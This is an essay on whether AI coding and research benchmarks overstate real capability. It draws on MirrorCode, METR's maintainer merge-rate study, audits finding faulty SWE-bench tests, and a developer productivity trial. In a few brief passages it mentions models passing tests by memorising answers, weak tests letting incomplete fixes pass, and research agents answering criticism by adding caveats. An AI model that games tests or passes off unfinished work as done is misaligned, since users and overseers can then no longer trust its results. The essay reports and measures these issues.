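Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies optimise for what they can score, but outsiders don't know how much they can score. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, suspects that companies train on many more kinds of task than outsiders see. If so, companies may already be targeting some of the skills that forecasters list as gaps, and the bias is smaller than public benchmarks suggest.

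The argument also holds only if optimisation raises measured skills more than unmeasured ones. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, gives some evidence that models strong in one can be weak in the other, because it scores the same work in two ways. The basic score ignores style and design. The "tasteful" score also includes a judge's rating of taste and a list of design preferences for each task. Of the four models covered in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score, 56.8%, and the lowest tasteful score, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a basic score of 46.5% and a tasteful score of 29.1%. About 63% of Fable 5's basic successes were also tasteful, against 28% of GPT-5.5's. These figures come from the benchmark's maker and cover one month, so they are evidence about the models' level of taste but not about how fast it improves.

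Burnham is less worried about how well test results carry over to work. He thinks a benchmark score reliably predicts performance on tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people go wrong when they expect more. He adds that coding agents have proved useful for plenty of work that doesn't obviously resemble any published test. Adamczewski replies that nobody can say which tasks count as similar, and that he has been surprised in the same direction too often to blame naivety. He thinks long, complicated real work may be inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. They agree about the scores and mostly about usefulness, but disagree about whether choosing better tasks would fix the problem.

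Even if unmeasured skills have improved slowly, that may not be inevitable. Another participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that companies might be right to neglect taste for a while. If their researchers have more good ideas than time to implement them, faster coding is worth more than better judgement, and companies can work on judgement once coding is fast. On this view, the slow trend reflects companies' priorities, which can change within a year.

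### When a gap becomes a target

If somebody builds a good test of one of the missing skills, companies will optimise for it, and the skill may start to improve as fast as skills that already have benchmarks. The measurement-bias argument therefore implies slow progress only while nobody measures the skill. This also makes the argument very hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any fast result as progress on a benchmark and point to whatever is still unmeasured.

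People have begun to build benchmarks for research judgement. Anthropic's TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and tests whether a model can pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 48% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort, which is about chance, and 60% at its highest. The designers estimate that human researchers agree with the answers 77% of the time. The raters' initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after the raters had discussed their scores and the designers had kept only the confident ones.

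In a study of management research, eleven leading models sorted research pitches into four tiers of quality and got 31% right on average, where guessing would get 25%. Panels of journal editors and board members got 42% right by majority vote. Models that the researchers fine-tuned on years of publication decisions beat both groups, so at least one kind of judgement improved quickly once there was data to train on. But those models learned to predict which papers journals accept, and a researcher also needs to know which ideas will work. One of TASTE's designers doubts that training for one such benchmark would carry over easily to others, arguing that models would already be much stronger if it did.

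The commenter expected companies to make serious attempts at the unmeasurable skills around 2027 or 2028, after scaling and optimizing for benchmarks had visibly failed to produce them. TASTE appeared somewhat earlier, in 2026, although it is a small start with 92 pairs of proposals.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives a different reason for a large gap, arguing that models don't learn on the job. He says people become valuable at work largely by learning about the job and correcting their own mistakes over months, but a model doesn't improve this way however often someone uses it. Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, likewise writes that even the most powerful models struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience.

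Most benchmarks would miss this weakness because every attempt starts from scratch, for METR's human testers as well as for models. A model could therefore match people on every task in the suite and still fall behind a colleague who has had the job for a year. In one respect, this claim goes further than a claim of measurement bias, because it implies that more of the same training might never close the gap.

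How much an AI system's lack of experience on the job matters depends on whether written notes can replace that experience. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are already extremely good, compared with people, at picking up the state of a complicated project as long as it is written down. That would cover much of what a new programmer learns from a codebase and its documentation, but not what employees know and have never recorded. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of a job depends on such unrecorded knowledge.

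### Do research benchmarks measure research?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether tests of AI agents' ability to do AI research measure what they claim to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they point out that most of these tests consist of narrow tasks with easily verified results, whereas a researcher often can't tell whether an approach is working and has to backtrack or try something unconventional.

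Researchers tested AI agents on open-ended research by giving them the main questions from two unpublished papers, one per agent. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for calls to the model, and computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents were competent at tasks that could be specified in advance, such as reading the literature, setting up the machines and running hundreds of experiments. They did badly at choosing which hypothesis deserved the time and at noticing when a line of work was no longer worth pursuing. Their own automated reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding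 caveats.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Not all the failures can be explained by poor judgement. The agents exceeded a strict page limit and left more than half of their budget unspent, and a short program could check for both. Some of what looks like poor research taste may be a simpler failure to follow instructions, which companies know how to fix through training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that early results from InnovationEval, another test of AI research, are also negative.

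### Why cheap checking helps twice

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt described two ways that easy checking improves performance on tasks such as software engineering (SWE). The first, which he already knew about, is in training. An AI company can automatically reward a model for every correct solution, and can use the same checks to compare versions of its training method. The second, which he had underrated, is when the finished model is at work. The model can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision does little damage, because a later test exposes it.

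Tasks fall into three groups, depending on who can check the work. In the first, the model can easily check its own work. In the second, the company can check the result for training, but the model can't easily do so while it works. In the third, checking is hard for everyone. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops far more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third.

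That ordering is some evidence against the measurement-bias argument. If the gap came mainly from companies' choice of training targets, we would expect performance to drop most between tasks that a company can score and tasks that it can't, but Greenblatt sees the largest drop among tasks that companies can score. His impression comes from using the models, not from a controlled comparison. If he is right, customers could close part of the gap by supplying tests, without waiting for a better model.

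Needing new ideas is a separate difficulty from being hard to check. A model that works by making small corrections can complete a large amount of routine programming, but it has more trouble with a problem that has to be understood as a whole before starting. Greenblatt puts software that runs on many machines at once, and software built around clever algorithms, in this harder group. His most striking estimates are therefore for tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

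| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in early 2026 | Compared with METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-verify programming that needs few new ideas | A month to several years | About 20 times as long, plausibly well over 100 |
| METR's task suite | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | |
| Tasks picked at random inside AI companies | Roughly 4 to 6 hours | Two or three times shorter |

The top row and the comparisons come from Greenblatt, and the 4 to 6 hours come from applying his comparison to METR's figure. He had expected the horizon in the top row to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, so he was wrong by a factor of five about how much easy checking would help. He also thinks the top-row horizon is much shorter at 90% success than at 50%. He expected the 90% horizon to still be only hours or days at the end of 2026, when he thought the 50% horizon would have reached years or decades.

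The horizons in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 40 to 60, or between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 21 to 24 months of progress. Two people could agree about everything a model can do today and still make automation forecasts nearly two years apart because one is thinking of rebuilding software and the other of an ordinary week's work at an AI company.

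How easy a task is to check doesn't explain every difference in how well agents perform. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though tests can catch many faults in such code.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Large projects are easiest to check when they copy something that already exists. Developers used AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the Rust programming language in about a week. That is impressive for software of that size, but a port has an unusually good specification, because anyone unsure what the new version should do can run the old one.

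MirrorCode turns this kind of work into a benchmark. The AI has to rebuild one of 25 command-line programs without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation, and call a tool that scores its version on the visible tests. To pass, its program must produce exactly the original's output on every test, including a hidden set that makes up 34% of the tests on average. The hidden tests stop a model from passing by storing the right answers in a table.

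The best-known result in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly they failed. Even two weeks of work is about 80 hours, far beyond the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for the slightly older Opus 4.6. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the preliminary results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

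However, the estimates in weeks are guesses. Nobody has timed a person on these tasks, and in the Epoch AI podcast Adamczewski called his own estimate for another program of about the same size "extremely speculative". The models have also probably seen the original code of these public programs in training. But when Epoch AI screened for memorisation, it found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they showed signs of having memorised. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may explain some. The leading model, Opus 4.7, scored 56% when the full benchmark came out, as The Decoder reported, and every model failed on the most complex programs.

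Adamczewski explains the successes the same way Greenblatt does. Because the task is precisely specified, the model can always check roughly how much progress it has made. It can keep working long after filling its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) by summarising its work so far. One attempt ran for 19 days without human help.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, also asks models to rebuild programs they can run but not read, but it gives them less help than MirrorCode does. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, it limits each attempt to a thousand steps and six hours, and the models have to find out how the program behaves by experimenting with it. They spent 23% to 34% of their actions on these experiments. None of the nine models in the original study fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs, although some were small utilities. The difference from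 MirrorCode's results may not be due only to MirrorCode's visible tests, because ProgramBench also gives models much less time, and its largest programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, have far more behaviour than their documentation describes.

Some projects combine work that is easy to check with work that is hard to check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight attempts to update scientific programs. In one, agents helped rebuild a tool of more than 20,000 lines that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. The new version gave the same results as the old one in more than 99.8% of cases. Across the eight projects, however, the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their results were scientifically correct, and the researchers' effort moved from writing code to verifying it.

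### Is it checking, or splitting up the work?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post proposed another reason for these successes. If a company could hire any number of people to rebuild a program, but each worked on it for only a few days before handing over to a stranger, they would probably still finish. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, look at how the original program behaves, fix the problem and check that nothing else had broken. The code would be ugly and full of mistakes wherever the tests didn't cover it, roughly like the AI versions. If the horizon is measured by how long each worker needs to stay, it might be a few days or a week for these tasks instead of months or years.

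Greenblatt largely accepted the point. He answered that he wasn't assuming unlimited labour, since the AI cost between 1% and 100% of what a person would charge. He also thought that a horizon of about a week on this stricter definition could speed up AI research a lot, while a one-week horizon on METR's definition would matter much less.

If models do well on tasks that are easy to check mainly because companies can train on them, more training on other such tasks should bring similar gains. If they do well because the work divides into small independent pieces, work that doesn't divide shouldn't see such gains, even when its results are easy to check. Greenblatt's trials fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two huge programming projects, but with the same setup they made between a few days' and a little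 over a week's worth of progress on an AI research task whose results were also easy to check. There, they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The comparison is only suggestive, because this was a single task and its starting point was already well optimised.

### Why Greenblatt shortened his timelines anyway

Most AI research isn't easy to verify in Greenblatt's sense. A company's experiments are often expensive to run, and designing them and interpreting the results takes judgement. His fairly short list of suitable work includes writing fast versions of experiments that researchers have already specified, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. He expects that a company with superb AI for only these tasks would get a moderate speedup and then hit another bottleneck.

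Even so, the writer of the Redwood Research post roughly doubles his estimate of the probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. Part of the reason is that several models in a row had beaten his expectations, managing hard tasks sooner than he had thought they would. He also expected companies to increase their training compute substantially in 2026. He concluded that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works better than he had believed. He also found that performance on very large tasks depended heavily on the software that divides the work among copies of the model, which suggested that people were getting less out of existing models than they could.

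Greenblatt also regards these tasks as the first real example of a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the pattern for which Lifland and Jurkovic had little evidence in 2025. A model that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes can in principle keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. Models reach that point sooner on work that is easy to check. The objection about splitting up the work damages this part of his case most, because if the real horizon is closer to a week, the apparent faster-than-exponential growth may partly come from how he counts the hours.

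He also gives the strongest reason against a bigger update. He thinks AI has quite poor taste and judgement in many areas, and that both are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. He tentatively suggests that this is because judgement comes mainly from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), which improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. The 2025 commenter made a similar claim but didn't give a number.

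The number allows a rough check on Lifland's forecast. Five of his gaps are hard to measure: engineering complexity, feedback loops, parallel projects, specialisation and the unknown gaps. Together they would take 17.6 months to close at the 2024 pace. If progress on them is two to three times slower than he assumed, they would take an extra 18 to 35 months at that pace, or about 9 to 18 calendar months at the faster speeds in his model. The delay would probably be longer, since AI with poor judgement would also speed up research less than he assumes. A delay of this size would matter a good deal to a forecast of a superhuman coder in 2028, but much less to a forecast of whether one arrives in the next ten years.

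Greenblatt's forecast still allows for slow progress. His median estimate is that, by early 2031, a leading AI company would rather lose all its human researchers and programmers than go back to the AI of 2020. He describes his views as unstable, and had moved towards longer timelines in the week before he wrote. He also thinks that very fast engineers with unremarkable research taste would be enough for a large speedup, because much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. If he is right about that, AI's weakness in judgement is less of a reason to expect slow progress.

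### Do messy tasks improve at the same rate?

METR's original 2025 study of time horizons compared trends on tidy and messy tasks. Its researchers rated tasks on 16 aspects of messiness, such as whether mistakes are irreversible, whether the environment changes during the task, and whether the agent has any way to verify its work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds, and METR saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Similarly, Greenblatt reports that inside AI companies, the gap of two or three times between METR's tasks and randomly chosen ones doesn't seem to be growing quickly.

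The comparison covers only mildly messy tasks. None scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9. More fundamentally, METR could grade the tasks automatically, so a company could in principle have trained on similar work, however messy it was. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that any messiness slows progress, but weak evidence about work that nobody knows how to grade.

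In 2026, a researcher tried to track progress on one of the harder tasks over a longer period. He asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six. A correct reproduction needs a judge that can decide from so few pixels and a search procedure that plans the debaters' moves. Each model had three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met.

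Nearly every attempt at a correct reproduction failed until GPT-5, after which most succeeded. But the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, so progress was measurable about three years before anyone would have had a use for the result. Some of the late failures were very close. GPT-4.1 and o3 produced code that looked mostly right but had errors such as a missing minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners.

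The researcher gives two reasons not to infer long timelines from models' weakness on hard-to-check work. First, each new model can come closer to solving a research problem while its output remains unusable, so someone who tries each one may wrongly conclude that nothing is improving. Second, a task can seem impossible to score only because current attempts are too poor to tell apart. Models' code in 2023 would have earned no credit under the same 14 requirements that later separated good attempts from bad ones.

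This method also avoids the problem of gaps becoming targets, because no company can have trained its 2023 models on a list written in 2026. But it tests only one task, which favours AI because the experiment had been public for years, most of the work is programming, and the models never had to decide whether the experiment was worth doing. A steady rise in requirements met also doesn't show whether progress was as fast as on ordinary benchmarks. It does weaken the commenter's original evidence, since users can't tell whether a skill is improving quickly or slowly until the output becomes good enough to keep.

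## Would code that passes a benchmark be accepted by the people who maintain the software?

When someone submits a pull request (a proposed set of changes, or patch) to an open-source project, the project's maintainers decide whether the code is good enough to merge into the project or needs changes. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from pull requests that maintainers merged, but it uses automated tests to judge the AI's patches. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush of METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge the AI patches that pass those tests.

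### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects are among the benchmark's 12 and account for 95 of its 500 issues. Models' test scores on the 95 issues are close to their scores on the whole benchmark, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

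The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

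METR asked the maintainers to review patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. They didn't have the automated checks that usually run on a new patch, though they knew each patch had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because the agents hadn't been prompted to write proper ones. The second exception helps the AI, since maintainers would often reject a patch for missing tests alone.

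METR counted a patch as rejected if it failed the benchmark's tests. To check that this was fair, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues.

### Why a merge rate of 34% counts as 50%

Maintainers also reject some good work. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. It would therefore be unfair to expect a model to reach 100%, so METR divides each model's merge rate by the human rate. A model whose patches maintainers merge 34% of the time would score 34 / 68 = 50%.

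After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points, so about ten points of it reflect how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were with everyone. METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of issues and had an adjusted merge rate of about 32%. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

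The adjustment adds some uncertainty that METR's error bars leave out. With only 47 human patches, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap at roughly 17 to 30 points. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since those patches were already part of the projects. That would raise the human rate and make the AI look worse.

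The gap remains even when small objections to nearly finished work are ignored. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were still roughly half what the tests suggested.

### Is the gap growing?

Adjusted merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. This difference is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and it changes a lot with the choice of models and projects. The gap in levels is nine times its standard error. In the table, standard errors are in brackets, and a positive number in the last column means merge rates improved more slowly than test scores.

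| Sample | Level gap, in points | Trend gap, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models and projects, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The level gap is clear in every row. The trend gap is barely distinguishable from noise when METR excludes GPT-5, the one model that wasn't a leader on this benchmark, and it changes sign for scikit-learn. METR calls the trend result only suggestive, and a firmer result would need many more models and tasks.

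Even if the 9.6-point gap between the trends is real, it doesn't show that the tests are becoming a worse guide to what maintainers accept. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had merged the same share of test-passing patches, 57%, from every model, merge rates would have risen by 57% of 28 points, or about 16 points a year. The gap would then have been about 12 points a year, so a constant share is enough to explain the whole result.

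One blogger concluded from the same five merge rates that models hadn't become better at programming for over a year, but five points are too few to support that. He left out one model at a time and tried to predict its merge rate from the others, and a flat line made smaller errors than a rising one. When the first or last model is left out, though, a sloping line fitted to the other four can miss it badly even if progress is real. The sample also mixes companies' largest models with cheaper ones.

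### What the gap costs in time horizon

METR also converted both kinds of score into time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each issue takes a person.

| Model | 50% horizon by the tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
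| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Sonnet 4.5, METR estimates that the overstatement is roughly sevenfold, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. The ratio is about 2 for the oldest model and 20 for GPT-5, so these estimates are unstable. Most issues in the benchmark take people similar amounts of time, so METR had to extrapolate to find the 50% point. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which METR says is too wide to take seriously.

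The sevenfold figure may also be too high. METR's description of these fits doesn't mention the human baseline. If the fits left it out, a model had to reach 50% on a scale where human patches only reach 68%.

Becker, one of the four researchers, doesn't regard a gap of this size as a serious obstacle. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports his view that capabilities double every three to six months, so even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly. At that rate, they would close in about 3 to 20 months. His argument works if merge rates keep pace with test scores, and the study is too small to show whether they do.

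### What was wrong with the rejected patches

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting patches. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Some patches solved the issue but broke something else. In the most serious cases, the patch didn't solve the issue or had bugs of its own. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for failures of basic function. Better instructions might fix a model's style, but a patch that leaves the bug in place is useless, and the tests had missed these failures.

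The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more test-passing patches that didn't work. Opus 4's merge rate was hardly better than 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. A forecaster who looked only at merge rates would have missed that progress. Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. GPT-5.5 later showed a similar weakness on Senior SWE-Bench, where it had the best basic score but the worst score for taste.

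METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The human patches in the baseline were the finished versions. METR tested only one agent setup and thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The newest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the study provides no direct evidence about the models programmers were using by the time it appeared.

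### The 2025 study of harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had made a smaller version of this comparison the year before, using 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues came from the trial in which AI tools had slowed developers down, and had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

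An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human authors' tests on 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points, which is about what one would expect from its one-hour time horizon. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches, one per issue, and judged that none could be merged without changes. The table shows their findings.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
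| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The earlier study's reviewers accepted none of its 15 patches, but only the four that passed the tests can be compared with the later study, where maintainers accepted roughly half. Even at that rate, maintainers would reject all four one time in sixteen. The earlier reviewers also expected patches to include adequate tests, a requirement METR later waived. All four lacked them, which was enough to fail the ordinary standard. The 2026 study therefore probably understates the gap for projects that insist on tests.

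METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair the patches. For the four that passed, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. An unmergeable patch can therefore save someone time, provided that reading and understanding it takes less time than the patch saves. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' own developers. Both projects also have stricter rules than most software projects, and an agent with instructions written for the project might have met more of them.

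### When the tests are wrong

Benchmark tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keep 500. It later audited 138 of those that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults in the tests or the problem description.

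In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

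About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the error rate was only 5% to 10%, partly because every issue came from a fix that maintainers had merged. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If no model could pass the faulty problems honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, so the slowdown may have been due more to the benchmark than to the models.

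Some models passed faulty problems anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it got the parameter from the software's release notes, which it had seen in training. This is contamination, meaning that the problem, its solution or closely related text was in the model's training data. To look for more, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI found that models did better on problems they had seen in training, but did not say how many points this added to their scores.

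The Decoder notes that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals look better than they are. That possible motive is a reason to want an independent audit, but OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model, and anyone can check the faulty tests.

OpenAI's findings complicate METR's assumption that a patch which fails the tests should be rejected. METR found one wrongful rejection among 27 issues, while OpenAI found faults in more than half of the problems it audited. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely to be the reason. METR looked at particular failed patches, and a weak patch can fail a bad test and still be wrong. But METR's sample was small and not random, and wrongful rejections will make up more of the failures as models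 improve. A future study would have to send maintainers the failed patches too. Contamination could also raise both of METR's measures, because a patch that a model recalls from memory is one that a maintainer has already approved.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, where it had found contamination to be rarer and milder. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

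OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and their review identified 249 as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

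The faults can again make scores too low or too high. Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements that the instructions left out. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be sound solutions that happened to meet the tests' requirements, but some probably come from weak tests.

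Forecasters can't correct for these errors with a single downward adjustment to scores. Strict tests hold down scores near the top of the scale and make recent progress look slower than it is. Weak tests raise scores, and contamination makes progress look faster if newer models have seen more of the answers. Nobody has measured how much these errors cancel out.

### Do newer models do better?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of METR's study with 2026 models. The nearest thing is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers for projects they maintain, with over 40 hours of work on each task. The developers list the faults that would stop them merging a patch, and a patch with any of these faults scores zero. The rest are scored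 on quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task it had to send every warning message through a new function. It did so only for the first line of each long message and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the code would break if someone later changed where warnings go, so the solution failed.

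These scores can't show whether the gap has shrunk since Sonnet 4.5. Cognition chose the tasks to be hard and doesn't report how the same patches would do on ordinary tests alone. Programs and a language model grade the patches using the maintainers' criteria, so no maintainer reads them. There is no baseline equivalent to METR's 68%. Each task's author has written a solution that scores near 100%, but another maintainer of the same project might well reject it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the revised version "Not enough info". But the results show that a leading model of mid-2026 still wrote plenty of code that fell short of maintainers' standards.

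Records of real pull requests avoid the artificial setting. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that when patches were meant to make software run faster, projects merged 41% of those from coding agents and 80% of those from people. The ratio of these rates is close to one-half, like METR's, but this may be a coincidence. The 41% includes patches that would have failed any test, and people may submit an agent's work with less care than their own.

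A merge doesn't guarantee that the code works either. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the promised speedup on the main workload, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. When a fix was needed, the same agent supplied it about 70% of the time. Little about the pull requests at the time of merging showed which would need more work, so maintainers could not easily have caught the problems by being stricter.

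## How much faster do developers work with AI?

A patch that is good enough to merge may not have saved anyone time. To find out whether AI saves time, researchers have to time people working with and without it.

### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

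Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

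In METR's trial, developers had to define their tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so AI couldn't inflate the result by producing more code or more pull requests, which several earlier studies had counted. Other researchers had timed people on artificial tasks. One experiment found a 56% speedup, but the task was to write a very basic web server that passed tests the developers could see. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, lists METR's trial as the first independent randomised one among the studies it covers.

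The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which means they worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

### Felt speed and measured speed

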